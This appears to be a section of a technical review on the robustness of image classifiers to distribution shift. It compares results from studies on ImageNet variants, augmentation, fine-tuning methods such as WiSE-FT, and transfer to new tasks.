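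A single straight line would therefore be the wrong baseline for effective robustness, because the filter would make many models just above the bend look more robust than they are. Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline in two pieces that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy. By this measure, robustness interventions made little difference to effective robustness on ImageNet-A, which did not correlate with synthetic robustness.

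Adversarial filtering produces a test that is hard for the models available at the time, but that doesn't necessarily make it a harder distribution shift. In language research, when the adversarially filtered common-sense test Swag was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%. Progress on ImageNet-A, which was also adversarially filtered, took longer, but the best encoders now exceed 90%.

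### The evidence for partial transfer

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) disputed the conclusion that robustness to synthetic shifts rarely carries over to natural ones. It introduced ImageNet-R and a smaller set of 1,000 naturally blurry Flickr photographs, which can be compared directly with ImageNet-C's artificially blurred images.

They also introduced DeepAugment, an augmentation method that passes each training image through a second network, built to compress or enlarge images. The method distorts this network, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs, so the output has strange colours and textures but people can still recognise it. The team combined DeepAugment with AugMix, which layers simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. Neither method uses ImageNet-C's corruptions.

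The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and with both augmentations, in per cent:

| Test images | Ordinary training | DeepAugment and AugMix | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.8 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-C, four blurs | 35 | 55 | +20 |
| Real blurry photographs | 41.3 | 48.3 | +7.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1 | 46.8 | +10.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2 | 3.9 | +1.7 |

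ImageNet accuracy barely changed, so it can't explain the gains in robustness on blurry photographs and ImageNet-R, which come from synthetic changes to the training images. However, only about a third of the improvement on artificial blur appeared on real blur. The set of blurry photographs is also too small to separate methods with similar accuracy. AugMix and DeepAugment, each used alone, differ on it by 0.2 points, or two photographs.

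Taori and colleagues then added the DeepAugment models to their comparison. Their results on ImageNet-R agreed with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, with the ResNet-50 that used both augmentations showing an effective robustness of +10.2 points. When they left out standard models, adversarially trained models and models trained on extra data, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R rose to 0.76. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

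The two teams mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about which test set should represent natural shifts in general. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ordinary networks rely too much on texture, and that varied augmentation reduces this reliance by scrambling textures during training. That would help with embroidery and cartoons but do little for ImageNet-V2, whose photographs have much the same textures as ImageNet's.

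Two further tests in the same paper fit this account and show where the method stops working, although they are separate tasks with their own classes and training sets. Networks trained to classify North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors on shopfronts in France, and none of the augmentations helped much, presumably because the buildings themselves look different. On photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the item was hidden, OOD scores mostly followed ID scores.

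The effect of extra data is harder to judge on ImageNet-R. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet collection raised its accuracy there by only 1.1 points, while pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram pictures raised it from 42.5% to 75.8%. ImageNet's collectors excluded drawings and paintings, but Instagram is full of them, so ImageNet-R may hardly have been a shift for the second network.

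Adversarial training gave mixed results on the same pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 4.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues, however, report that an adversarially trained network with added denoising layers gained 5.7 points over its starting model, with an effective robustness of +22.7.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

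Researchers who test augmentation methods on ImageNet-C usually leave its 15 corruptions out of the training images to keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argued that this isn't enough. In one experiment, they trained networks on small CIFAR-10 images without motion blur among the augmentations. Geometric augmentations still made the networks much better at handling motion blur, while colour changes didn't help. The training recipe overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks a lot like blur.

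To measure such resemblances, they ran images through an ordinary trained network and recorded the features in its last hidden layer. They described each alteration t by the average change it makes to these features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

They then defined the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption as

d = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

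where c ranges over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the nearest augmentation and not the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero.

They calculated this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the distance and a network's error was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training images. Brightness and a few others were exceptions.

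If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and called the result ImageNet-C-bar. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would do about equally badly on both sets (58.1% and 57.7% error). They chose the corruptions before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The table shows how many points each method took off the ordinary network's error:

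| Augmentation method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Training on stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method kept some but not all of its gain. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. Patch Gaussian only adds noise to square patches of an image, whereas AugMix combines many kinds of change, so its images are more likely to resemble those with a corruption nobody planned for. The last three methods with DeepAugment or ANT in their names came as already trained networks with somewhat different training settings, so their figures are less comparable with the rest.

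Five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions, and three of them did better, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. But ten corruptions are a small sample. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend holding back a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers hold back test images. This advice still applies because augmentation, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), remains a dominant way to make networks robust to corruptions.

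Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance could also explain why the two 2020 studies disagreed, because the studies used different natural and synthetic images. The team did not test this on natural images. A later result from CNS-Bench, the 2025 benchmark of generated weather and style shifts, fits the idea. When Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of their generated images and ImageNet's training images, its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by two points. Eight of the benchmark's 14 shifts are styles such as cartoons, tattoos and plush toys, chosen with ImageNet-R in mind, so the synthetic training images closely resembled the natural test images.

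### Small improvements and larger models

New training methods often beat their predecessors on ImageNet by a percentage point or less. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) examined whether such margins carry over to other test sets. They took ResNet-50 networks that other teams had trained with 12 self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They added a linear classifier to each network and tested the combination on five variants of ImageNet.

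ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet ReaL, which is the original test set with corrected labels. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A the correlation was about 0.6. With only 12 networks, that figure is very uncertain (the usual 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.87), but some of the individual reversals are large:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
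|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 |

DINO ranked first of the 12 networks on ImageNet but seventh on ImageNet-R and eighth on sketches. MoCo was 0.7 points behind DINO on ImageNet but 5.5 ahead on ImageNet-R and 6.9 ahead on sketches. All the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so the training method alone can change robustness to drawings and paintings by several points. It made hardly any difference on ImageNet-V2, where the top three were within 0.3 points of one another, a margin too small to rank them on 10,000 photographs.

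ImageNet-A was of little use for comparing the 12 networks. All were ResNet-50s, the architecture used to filter ImageNet-A for images it misclassified, and they scored between 1.1% and 3.3%. OBoW scored highest, though it was only seventh on ImageNet. When Ozbulak and colleagues combined the five variants with a geometric mean, which gives weight to relative differences between low scores, OBoW came first overall because it had classified a few more ImageNet-A photographs correctly.

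Larger models usually do better on shifted images, but this may only reflect their higher accuracy on ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues counted model size among the things that improve robustness because a ResNet-152 beat a ResNet-50 by 5.2 points on ImageNet-R. The ResNet-152 was also more accurate on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Dünkel and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by calculating the correlation between size and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with in-distribution (ID) accuracy held fixed. It was −0.36 for DeiT-3, a family of transformer networks in five sizes. They conclude that larger models do better because of their higher ID accuracy, not their extra parameters. This agrees with the 2020 finding that a change of architecture mostly moves a model along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy.

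The conclusion may depend on which images are used to measure ID accuracy. On CNS-Bench's own images before any shift, the smallest and largest DeiT-3 models both score 92%. At the strongest shift, the smallest falls to 77% and the largest to 81%, a difference that accuracy on the unshifted images can't explain.

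## Does robustness survive when a model is fine-tuned for a new task?

Most of the tests so far used ImageNet's own classes, but most developers need others. When they adapt an ImageNet network to a new task, they replace its last layers and keep the rest, called the backbone. The resulting classifier may or may not inherit the backbone's robustness.

### Corrupting the new task's images

Yamada and Otani compared four networks trained on ImageNet. Three were ResNet-50s: one with ordinary training, one with DeepAugment and AugMix, and one with ANT, an augmentation method that adds learned noise to the training images. The fourth was Swin-T, a transformer of about the same size with no robustness intervention. Each network went through the same steps:

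1. Adapt it to a new task, either with the backbone frozen or with all the weights in training.
2. Measure its score on the new task's ordinary test images.
3. Apply ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to those images and measure the score again.
4. Express the loss as a share of the ordinary score, and compare it across networks and with the losses on ImageNet.

They call the average score on the corrupted images the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and its ratio to the ordinary score the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

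mPC = (1/15) · Σ P_c

rPC = mPC / P_clean

P_c is the score under corruption c, in the task's metric, and P_clean is the score on unaltered images. The relative drop is 1 − rPC. A classifier that gets 80% of clean images right and averages 60% over the corruptions has an rPC of 0.75 and a relative drop of 25%.

Dividing by the clean score puts tasks with different metrics on one scale, but it also favors models with low clean scores. In one of Yamada and Otani's object-detection tests, adding augmentation during fine-tuning cut the relative drop from 22.3% to 21.2%, even though the score on corrupted images fell from 28.3 to 24.8. The relative drop shrank because the clean score fell even more, from 36.4 to 31.5.

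For image classification, the new task was CIFAR-10, and the team trained all the weights. These are the relative drops before and after:

| Network | Drop on ImageNet | Drop on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Swin-T | 15.1% | 7.3% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy on CIFAR-10, although it had lost the most on ImageNet. This is weak evidence that robust pretraining does harm, because there was only one network per method and the gaps were less than two points. It is stronger evidence that the benefit disappeared, since DeepAugment and AugMix had nearly halved the drop on ImageNet. The corruptions were probably mild, because an ordinary ResNet-50 loses far more than 17% of its accuracy over ImageNet-C's full range of severities.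 In object detection and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), the robust ResNet-50s kept part of their advantage with either kind of training. With full fine-tuning, the detection drop was 21.8% for DeepAugment and AugMix and 26.5% for ordinary training.

Yamada and Otani expected Swin-T to do best after full fine-tuning. They reasoned that gradient updates can overwrite weights learned with augmentation but cannot change the network's architecture. Swin-T came first in detection and segmentation but last on CIFAR-10, the only classification task they tried, so their explanation fails there. One task is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with Wenzel and colleagues' much larger comparison, in which robustness to ImageNet shifts added little to clean ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of downstream results.

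The team also concluded that adversarial training doesn't help robustness transfer. They took four ResNet-50s trained against attackers of different strengths, where the strength ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. The network with the smallest ε lost the least on corrupted ImageNet images (20.7%, against 23.6% for the largest). After full fine-tuning for detection, the order reversed, and the same two networks lost 24.4% and 20.8%. A milder conclusion is possible, because all four networks lost a smaller share in detection than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. But clean scores fell as ε grew, so some of this may again be the effect of a low starting point.

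### Why adversarially trained networks can still transfer better

The four adversarially trained networks came from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), who had concluded in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that such models do transfer better. They adapted ordinary and adversarially trained networks to 12 classification tasks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. With frozen features, the adversarially trained networks scored higher on all 12 tasks, though by less than a quarter of a percentage point on three. They reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, against 81.3% for ordinary networks, and 81.2% on CIFAR-100, against 60.1%.

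Salman and colleagues' result need not contradict Yamada and Otani's, because the two teams measured different things. Salman and colleagues tested on clean images from the new task, so their 14-point gain on CIFAR-10 is a gain in in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Yamada and Otani measured the share of its clean accuracy that a network loses when the images are corrupted. A network can start with more useful features and still lose as large a share of its accuracy to blur or noise. The experiments also overlap little, because Yamada and Otani tried adversarially trained networks only on detection and segmentation, and always with full fine-tuning.

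The robust networks' advantage in clean accuracy also shrinks when all the weights are trained. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 14.2 points to 1.0 (98.7% against 97.7%), and on pets and flowers the ordinary networks are slightly ahead. A frozen backbone has to supply every feature the new classifier uses, whereas full fine-tuning can learn missing ones.

Salman and colleagues also had to choose ε separately for each task. The best value was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. They suspect that the best ε depends on how fine the differences between classes are, because a network trained to ignore small changes in an image will also ignore small differences between two models of aircraft, for example. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so when they are enlarged to ImageNet's size, each pixel is spread over many and the classes differ by large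 amounts. When the team shrank all 12 datasets to 32 pixels before enlarging them, the best values of ε became much more alike.

Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, and lower ImageNet accuracy usually predicts worse transfer. Salman and colleagues think accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. Among six architectures, all adversarially trained with ε = 3, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary networks.

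### How fine-tuning wears robustness away

Fine-tuning has no mechanism for preserving features that would help only on images unlike the new training images, so a network can lose the robustness it gained in pretraining without its in-distribution accuracy falling.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked this by measuring effective robustness after every pass through the training images. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, its 21,000-class version or Google's private collection of 300 million pictures, and fine-tuned them on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The shifted test set for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-10.1, which repeats CIFAR-10's collection procedure. The shifted test sets for ImageNet were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

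The pretrained networks rose well above the line for ordinary models, reached a peak partway through and then sank back towards it. Networks that started from random weights never rose noticeably above it. The peaks were higher for larger networks and for larger and more varied pretraining sets. By the end of training on ImageNet, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The pattern was the same for different learning rates and loss functions, and whether the team trained all the weights or just the last layer.

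In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell. Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaked would therefore give a model with more effective robustness but lower accuracy on both test sets.

At their peak, these networks also make unusual mistakes. Andreassen and colleagues identified the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that all their comparison models got wrong. A pretrained network at its peak classified a tenth of them (237 images) correctly, and the team could see no pattern in which images it got right. By the end of fine-tuning, its predictions were much closer to those of ordinary models.

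A network can retain most of its accuracy on an old task during fine-tuning and still lose its robustness on the new one. Andreassen and colleagues tried the standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned on an old task while it learns a new one. The remedy is to keep mixing in images from the old task. When they fine-tuned a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 alone, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet images mixed in, it kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than it had without them. Keeping the old class labels and changing the order of easy and hard images didn't help either.

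### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that works much better, at least for models that can already do the task before fine-tuning. They call it WiSE-FT. A developer fine-tunes the model as usual and then takes a weighted average of each weight before and after:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, and α for a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the same size, so it costs nothing extra to run. Trying another α needs no further training, and the team recommends 0.5 when a developer has no better information.

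It's a little surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts typically gives a network no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. When only the last layer is trained, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' outputs, which let them see why it helps. The two models make different mistakes, and the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images while the fine-tuned model is more confident on ordinary ones. The average therefore often matches the prediction of the model better suited to the image.

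The results for their main CLIP model, with all weights trained and α = 0.5, are as follows (accuracy in per cent, except for iWildCam):

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
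| ImageNet | ObjectNet | 68.5 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam | New cameras (macro F1) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

WiSE-FT averages the weights of a zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one. The averaged model beat both on every row of the results table, except on two sets of video frames for which the team trained only the last layer. On those, it beat the fine-tuned model but not the zero-shot one. On YTBB-Robust, one of the two sets, the zero-shot model scored 95.8%, the averaged model 89.7% and the fine-tuned model 66.5%.

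How much of this is effective robustness? For ImageNet-V2, the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary models gives an answer:

logit(acc₂) = 0.9225 · logit(acc₁) − 0.4896

Putting the CLIP accuracies into it gives these values:

| α | ImageNet | Predicted on ImageNet-V2 | Actual | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 64.7 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 74.2 | 77.5 | +3.3 |
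| 0.5 | 86.8 | 77.7 | 79.5 | +1.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | −0.1 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 6.3 points and removed all of the effective robustness. The average at α = 0.5 kept about a third of that robustness and had the highest accuracy of the four on both test sets.

The same calculation gives a different result on CIFAR-10.1, where WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 1.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. It also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 98.6% to 99.3%, and the team's line for CIFAR-10 (slope 0.8318, intercept −0.4736) predicts a 1.9-point gain on CIFAR-10.1 from that alone. The improvement therefore looks like a gain in standard accuracy rather than robustness. On the satellite images of FMoW, in-distribution accuracy fell slightly, from 73.3% to 73.0%, so it can't explain the 3.5-point gain on the shifted images. On iWildCam, in-distribution performance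 rose by 3.7 points, which may account for some of the 6.2-point gain on the shifted images.

Wortsman and colleagues also showed that a developer could easily miss the loss of robustness. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as eight points. A developer who compared only ImageNet accuracy would have had almost no indication of which model was more robust.

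The method requires the original model to have a classifier for the new task's classes already. CLIP can build one from the class names, but an ordinary ImageNet network has no output for a tumour or a species of antelope, so there is no θ₀ for its last layer.

### A harder test, with less data to fine-tune on

Most studies of robust fine-tuning adapt a model to ImageNet's full training set. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, turned this around and used the shifted test sets for training. They took eight variants of ImageNet, fine-tuned a model on one, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. Their measure is the average relative robustness:

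RI_i = (1/7) · Σ_{j≠i} (A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j))

A_i^(j) is the accuracy on variant j after fine-tuning on variant i, and A_pre^(j) is the accuracy on variant j before fine-tuning. The mean robustness improvement (mRI) averages the robustness improvement over all eight choices of i. The classes stay the same, so ImageNet-RIB tests adaptation to a new style or setting rather than to a wholly new task.

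The table gives mRI in points for versions of one medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on different data. All versions had been trained on ordinary ImageNet before the test, and the version in the first column had also been trained with strong augmentation.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, 21,000 classes | OpenAI, 400 million captioned images | LAION, 2 billion captioned images |
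|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +1.3 | −0.1 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probe | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +2.5 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Average of four models' weights | +3.9 | +2.7 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The last row averages the original model with three fine-tuned versions, two of which were trained with a penalty for drifting from the original.

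The models with the largest pretraining sets had the best accuracy on most variants before fine-tuning and the worst afterwards. Averaging the weights recovered only about half the loss. Freezing the backbone avoided nearly all of the loss, but usually gave lower accuracy on the variant used for training.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to combining a huge pretraining set with a small fine-tuning set, such as ImageNet-V2, which has only ten pictures per class. CLIP models pretrained on 12 or 15 million captioned images lost 7.1 and 2.6 points, while OpenAI's model of the same design lost 24.1. The LAION model's accuracy also collapsed when they fine-tuned it on small random parts of ImageNet's ordinary training set, so drawings and cartoons in the fine-tuning data were not the cause. Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause either, since these models learned the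 new images more slowly than a network pretrained on the 21,000-class ImageNet and still lost accuracy early on. The team says the underlying cause is unknown.

A small fine-tuning set can't fully explain the collapse. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a CLIP model of the same size on 16 ImageNet pictures per class and then averaged as usual. The averaged model scored 72.4% on ImageNet, 78.5% on ImageNet-R and 49.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, all slightly better than the zero-shot model. Wortsman and colleagues used a different training algorithm from Hwang and colleagues, with a very small learning rate. Hwang and colleagues kept the same settings for most of their comparisons, but report that the collapse persisted when they varied the learning rate and the length of training. Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile unless the details of training matter a good deal.

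The mRI also averages together large gains and losses. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, the ordinary ImageNet model's accuracy rose from 28.0% to 46.7% on ImageNet-Sketch but fell from 66.4% to 59.2% on ImageNet-V2. The average for this fine-tuning dataset was only +2.8. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some images, which inflates the gain on ImageNet-Sketch. The three synthetic variants also overlap, because all are altered copies of ImageNet's validation photographs. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the model's accuracy on the cartoon versions rose from 66.2% to 92.2%, but it had already trained on the same pictures in another form.

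### How much the pretraining data matter

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a more encouraging conclusion about pretraining in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, using a downstream task with far more data. They pretrained networks on many different datasets, fine-tuned each on iWildCam's 129,809 camera-trap photographs, and tested them on photographs from cameras the networks had not seen. For a given score on familiar cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet scored higher on the new cameras than networks trained from scratch.

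The height of that line depended mostly on the number of pretraining images:

- With 5,000 pretraining images, the networks were no more robust than those trained from scratch. With 25,000, a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, they were clearly more robust.
- At a fixed total of 60,000 or 300,000 images, it made no difference whether the team used more classes or more pictures of each class.
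- Pretraining on ImageNet's animals gave no more effective robustness than pretraining on its inanimate objects, although the new task consists entirely of animals.
- Covering fewer breeds or subtypes within each class had no effect, and iNaturalist's expert-labelled species did no better than ImageNet.

Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into five broad ones lowered robustness, as did replacing the photographs with computer-drawn fractals, but both still left it well above training from scratch. At 150,000 images, pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked as well as real ones, but at a million they did slightly worse.

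This seems to conflict with Andreassen and colleagues' finding that larger and more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks of effective robustness. But the sets they compared differed in both size and variety. Ramanujan and colleagues held size fixed while changing variety, so their result is better evidence of what variety does by itself, for this one task.

The researchers also found that the benefit of pretraining didn't fade on iWildCam, where the pretrained networks stayed close to the higher line at every stage of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always erase this benefit, and the outcome depends on the shift. The researchers don't know which property of iWildCam is responsible. On FMoW, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch fall on the same line, and on DomainNet the two lines differ for some pairs of styles but not for others.

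CLIP models fine-tuned on iWildCam fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet, even though OpenAI's versions were pretrained on 400 million images. Whatever makes zero-shot CLIP robust on ImageNet's variants gave them no extra effective robustness on iWildCam. OpenAI's CLIP did not collapse as it had in ImageNet-RIB, but it was also fine-tuned on a much larger dataset.

### Robust fine-tuning since 2025

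Most newer methods try to limit how far a model moves from its pretrained state. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) starts from CLIP and tests its method, GMixout, on distribution shifts and on datasets in which some classes are rare. It compares GMixout with methods including LoRA, full fine-tuning and the average of five separately fine-tuned models. Its preliminary experiments on DomainNet suggest that, for methods that train only part of a network, changing about 10% of the weights balances learning the task and staying robust well.

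*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) restricts changes to a fixed set of interpretable features. Its method beats WiSE-FT by an average of 0.2 points on ImageNet's shifted variants, so WiSE-FT's simple averaging was still close to the best result nearly five years after its introduction. The paper also reports the highest average accuracy on a range of other classification datasets, which the model classifies zero-shot after fine-tuning on ImageNet. A high score on this test shows that fine-tuning on ImageNet has not damaged CLIP's general abilities, but it doesn't measure robustness after fine-tuning on each of those other tasks, which a developer with a new task would need to know.

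Studies of that kind are still scarce. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) describes a full evaluation of fine-tuned models across attacks and datasets as work still to be done. It also asks whether anyone can pick a robust pretrained model without knowing how much data the new task will have or what those data look like. The opposite results from ImageNet-RIB and iWildCam suggest that this would be difficult.

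## Does a method that helps on one task help on another?

Developers can also reuse a method, such as an architecture or a training algorithm, on a new task instead of reusing the trained network. Some studies that compare methods across tasks report in-distribution (ID) accuracy on each new task, while others report accuracy on images from a shifted distribution. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

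### Accuracy on new tasks

Fang and colleagues measured only ID accuracy. Even their camera-trap photographs came from the same locations as the training images. They tuned 19 architectures separately for each of six practical tasks, then fitted a line to the models with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the new task, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet:

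| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera traps | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The correlations are rough because there are so few models, but on four of the tasks, a ten-point gain on ImageNet came with a gain of half a point or less. The satellite task had little room for improvement, since every model above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5%. The eye disease task had more room, and stronger augmentation, larger images and extra training data raised its score by at least three points. However, a deeper network trained with the same additions did slightly worse than a ResNet-50.

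An earlier study had found that better ImageNet models did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues reproduced that result on CIFAR-10, so their training set-up probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. They suspect the source of the images does, because all 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did, while images from hospitals, microscopes and camera traps are quite different. On five of the six practical tasks, a model's average score on the other practical tasks helped to predict its result beyond what its ImageNet accuracy could predict.

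In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) compared 39 models' scores on 23 robustness metrics, all using ImageNet's classes, with their accuracy on the 19 VTAB tasks, which include no distribution shifts of their own. Average robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with average VTAB accuracy, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted VTAB accuracy at least as well. When they subtracted each model's ImageNet accuracy from its robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12. Robust ImageNet models therefore seem to transfer well to new tasks mainly because they are accurate on ImageNet.

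To test scale, the same team pretrained a large ResNet on between one and 13 million images, for up to ten times as many steps, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The longest training on the most data removed 20–30% of the errors on most of the robustness tests. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the large network removed 5–20% of errors. Training the large network for longer could make the results worse unless it had the full 13 million images. ImageNet accuracy rose only slightly, so scale probably added some effective robustness, although a drop in raw error doesn't measure it. All of these tests used ImageNet's classes, and the VTAB evidence is about accuracy.

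### Ten tasks with shifts of their own

Wenzel and colleagues tested robustness on the new tasks themselves. They grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks, so that the datasets in each task shared the same labels. They fine-tuned networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, each on a single dataset. They then tested each network on held-out images from that dataset (ID accuracy) and on the other datasets in the task (OOD accuracy). The study covered more than 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of datasets.

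Six of the tasks are PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, and the other four are the image classification tasks in WILDS. SVIRO consists of computer-generated pictures of the rear seats of ten car models. It accounts for 90 of the 172 pairs because each car can be paired with nine others, so the team gave each task equal weight in its averages.

When they plotted OOD against ID accuracy, with a point for each network, they saw four patterns, which depended mostly on the task:

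| Pattern | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Networks with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy | Office-Home, trained on art and tested on clip art |
| Vertical line | Networks with almost the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy | Camelyon17, tested on tissue from a new hospital |
| Flat line near zero | Every network does badly on the shifted images | Terra Incognita, between some camera locations |
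| Shapeless cloud | ID accuracy says almost nothing about OOD accuracy | Terra Incognita, between other camera locations |

DomainNet and three of the WILDS tasks also gave rising lines, SVIRO gave mostly vertical ones, and PACS and VLCS gave some of each. A developer who picks the network with the best ID accuracy can expect it to be among the best on shifted images on Office-Home, but this helps little on Camelyon17, where ID accuracy hardly differs between networks.

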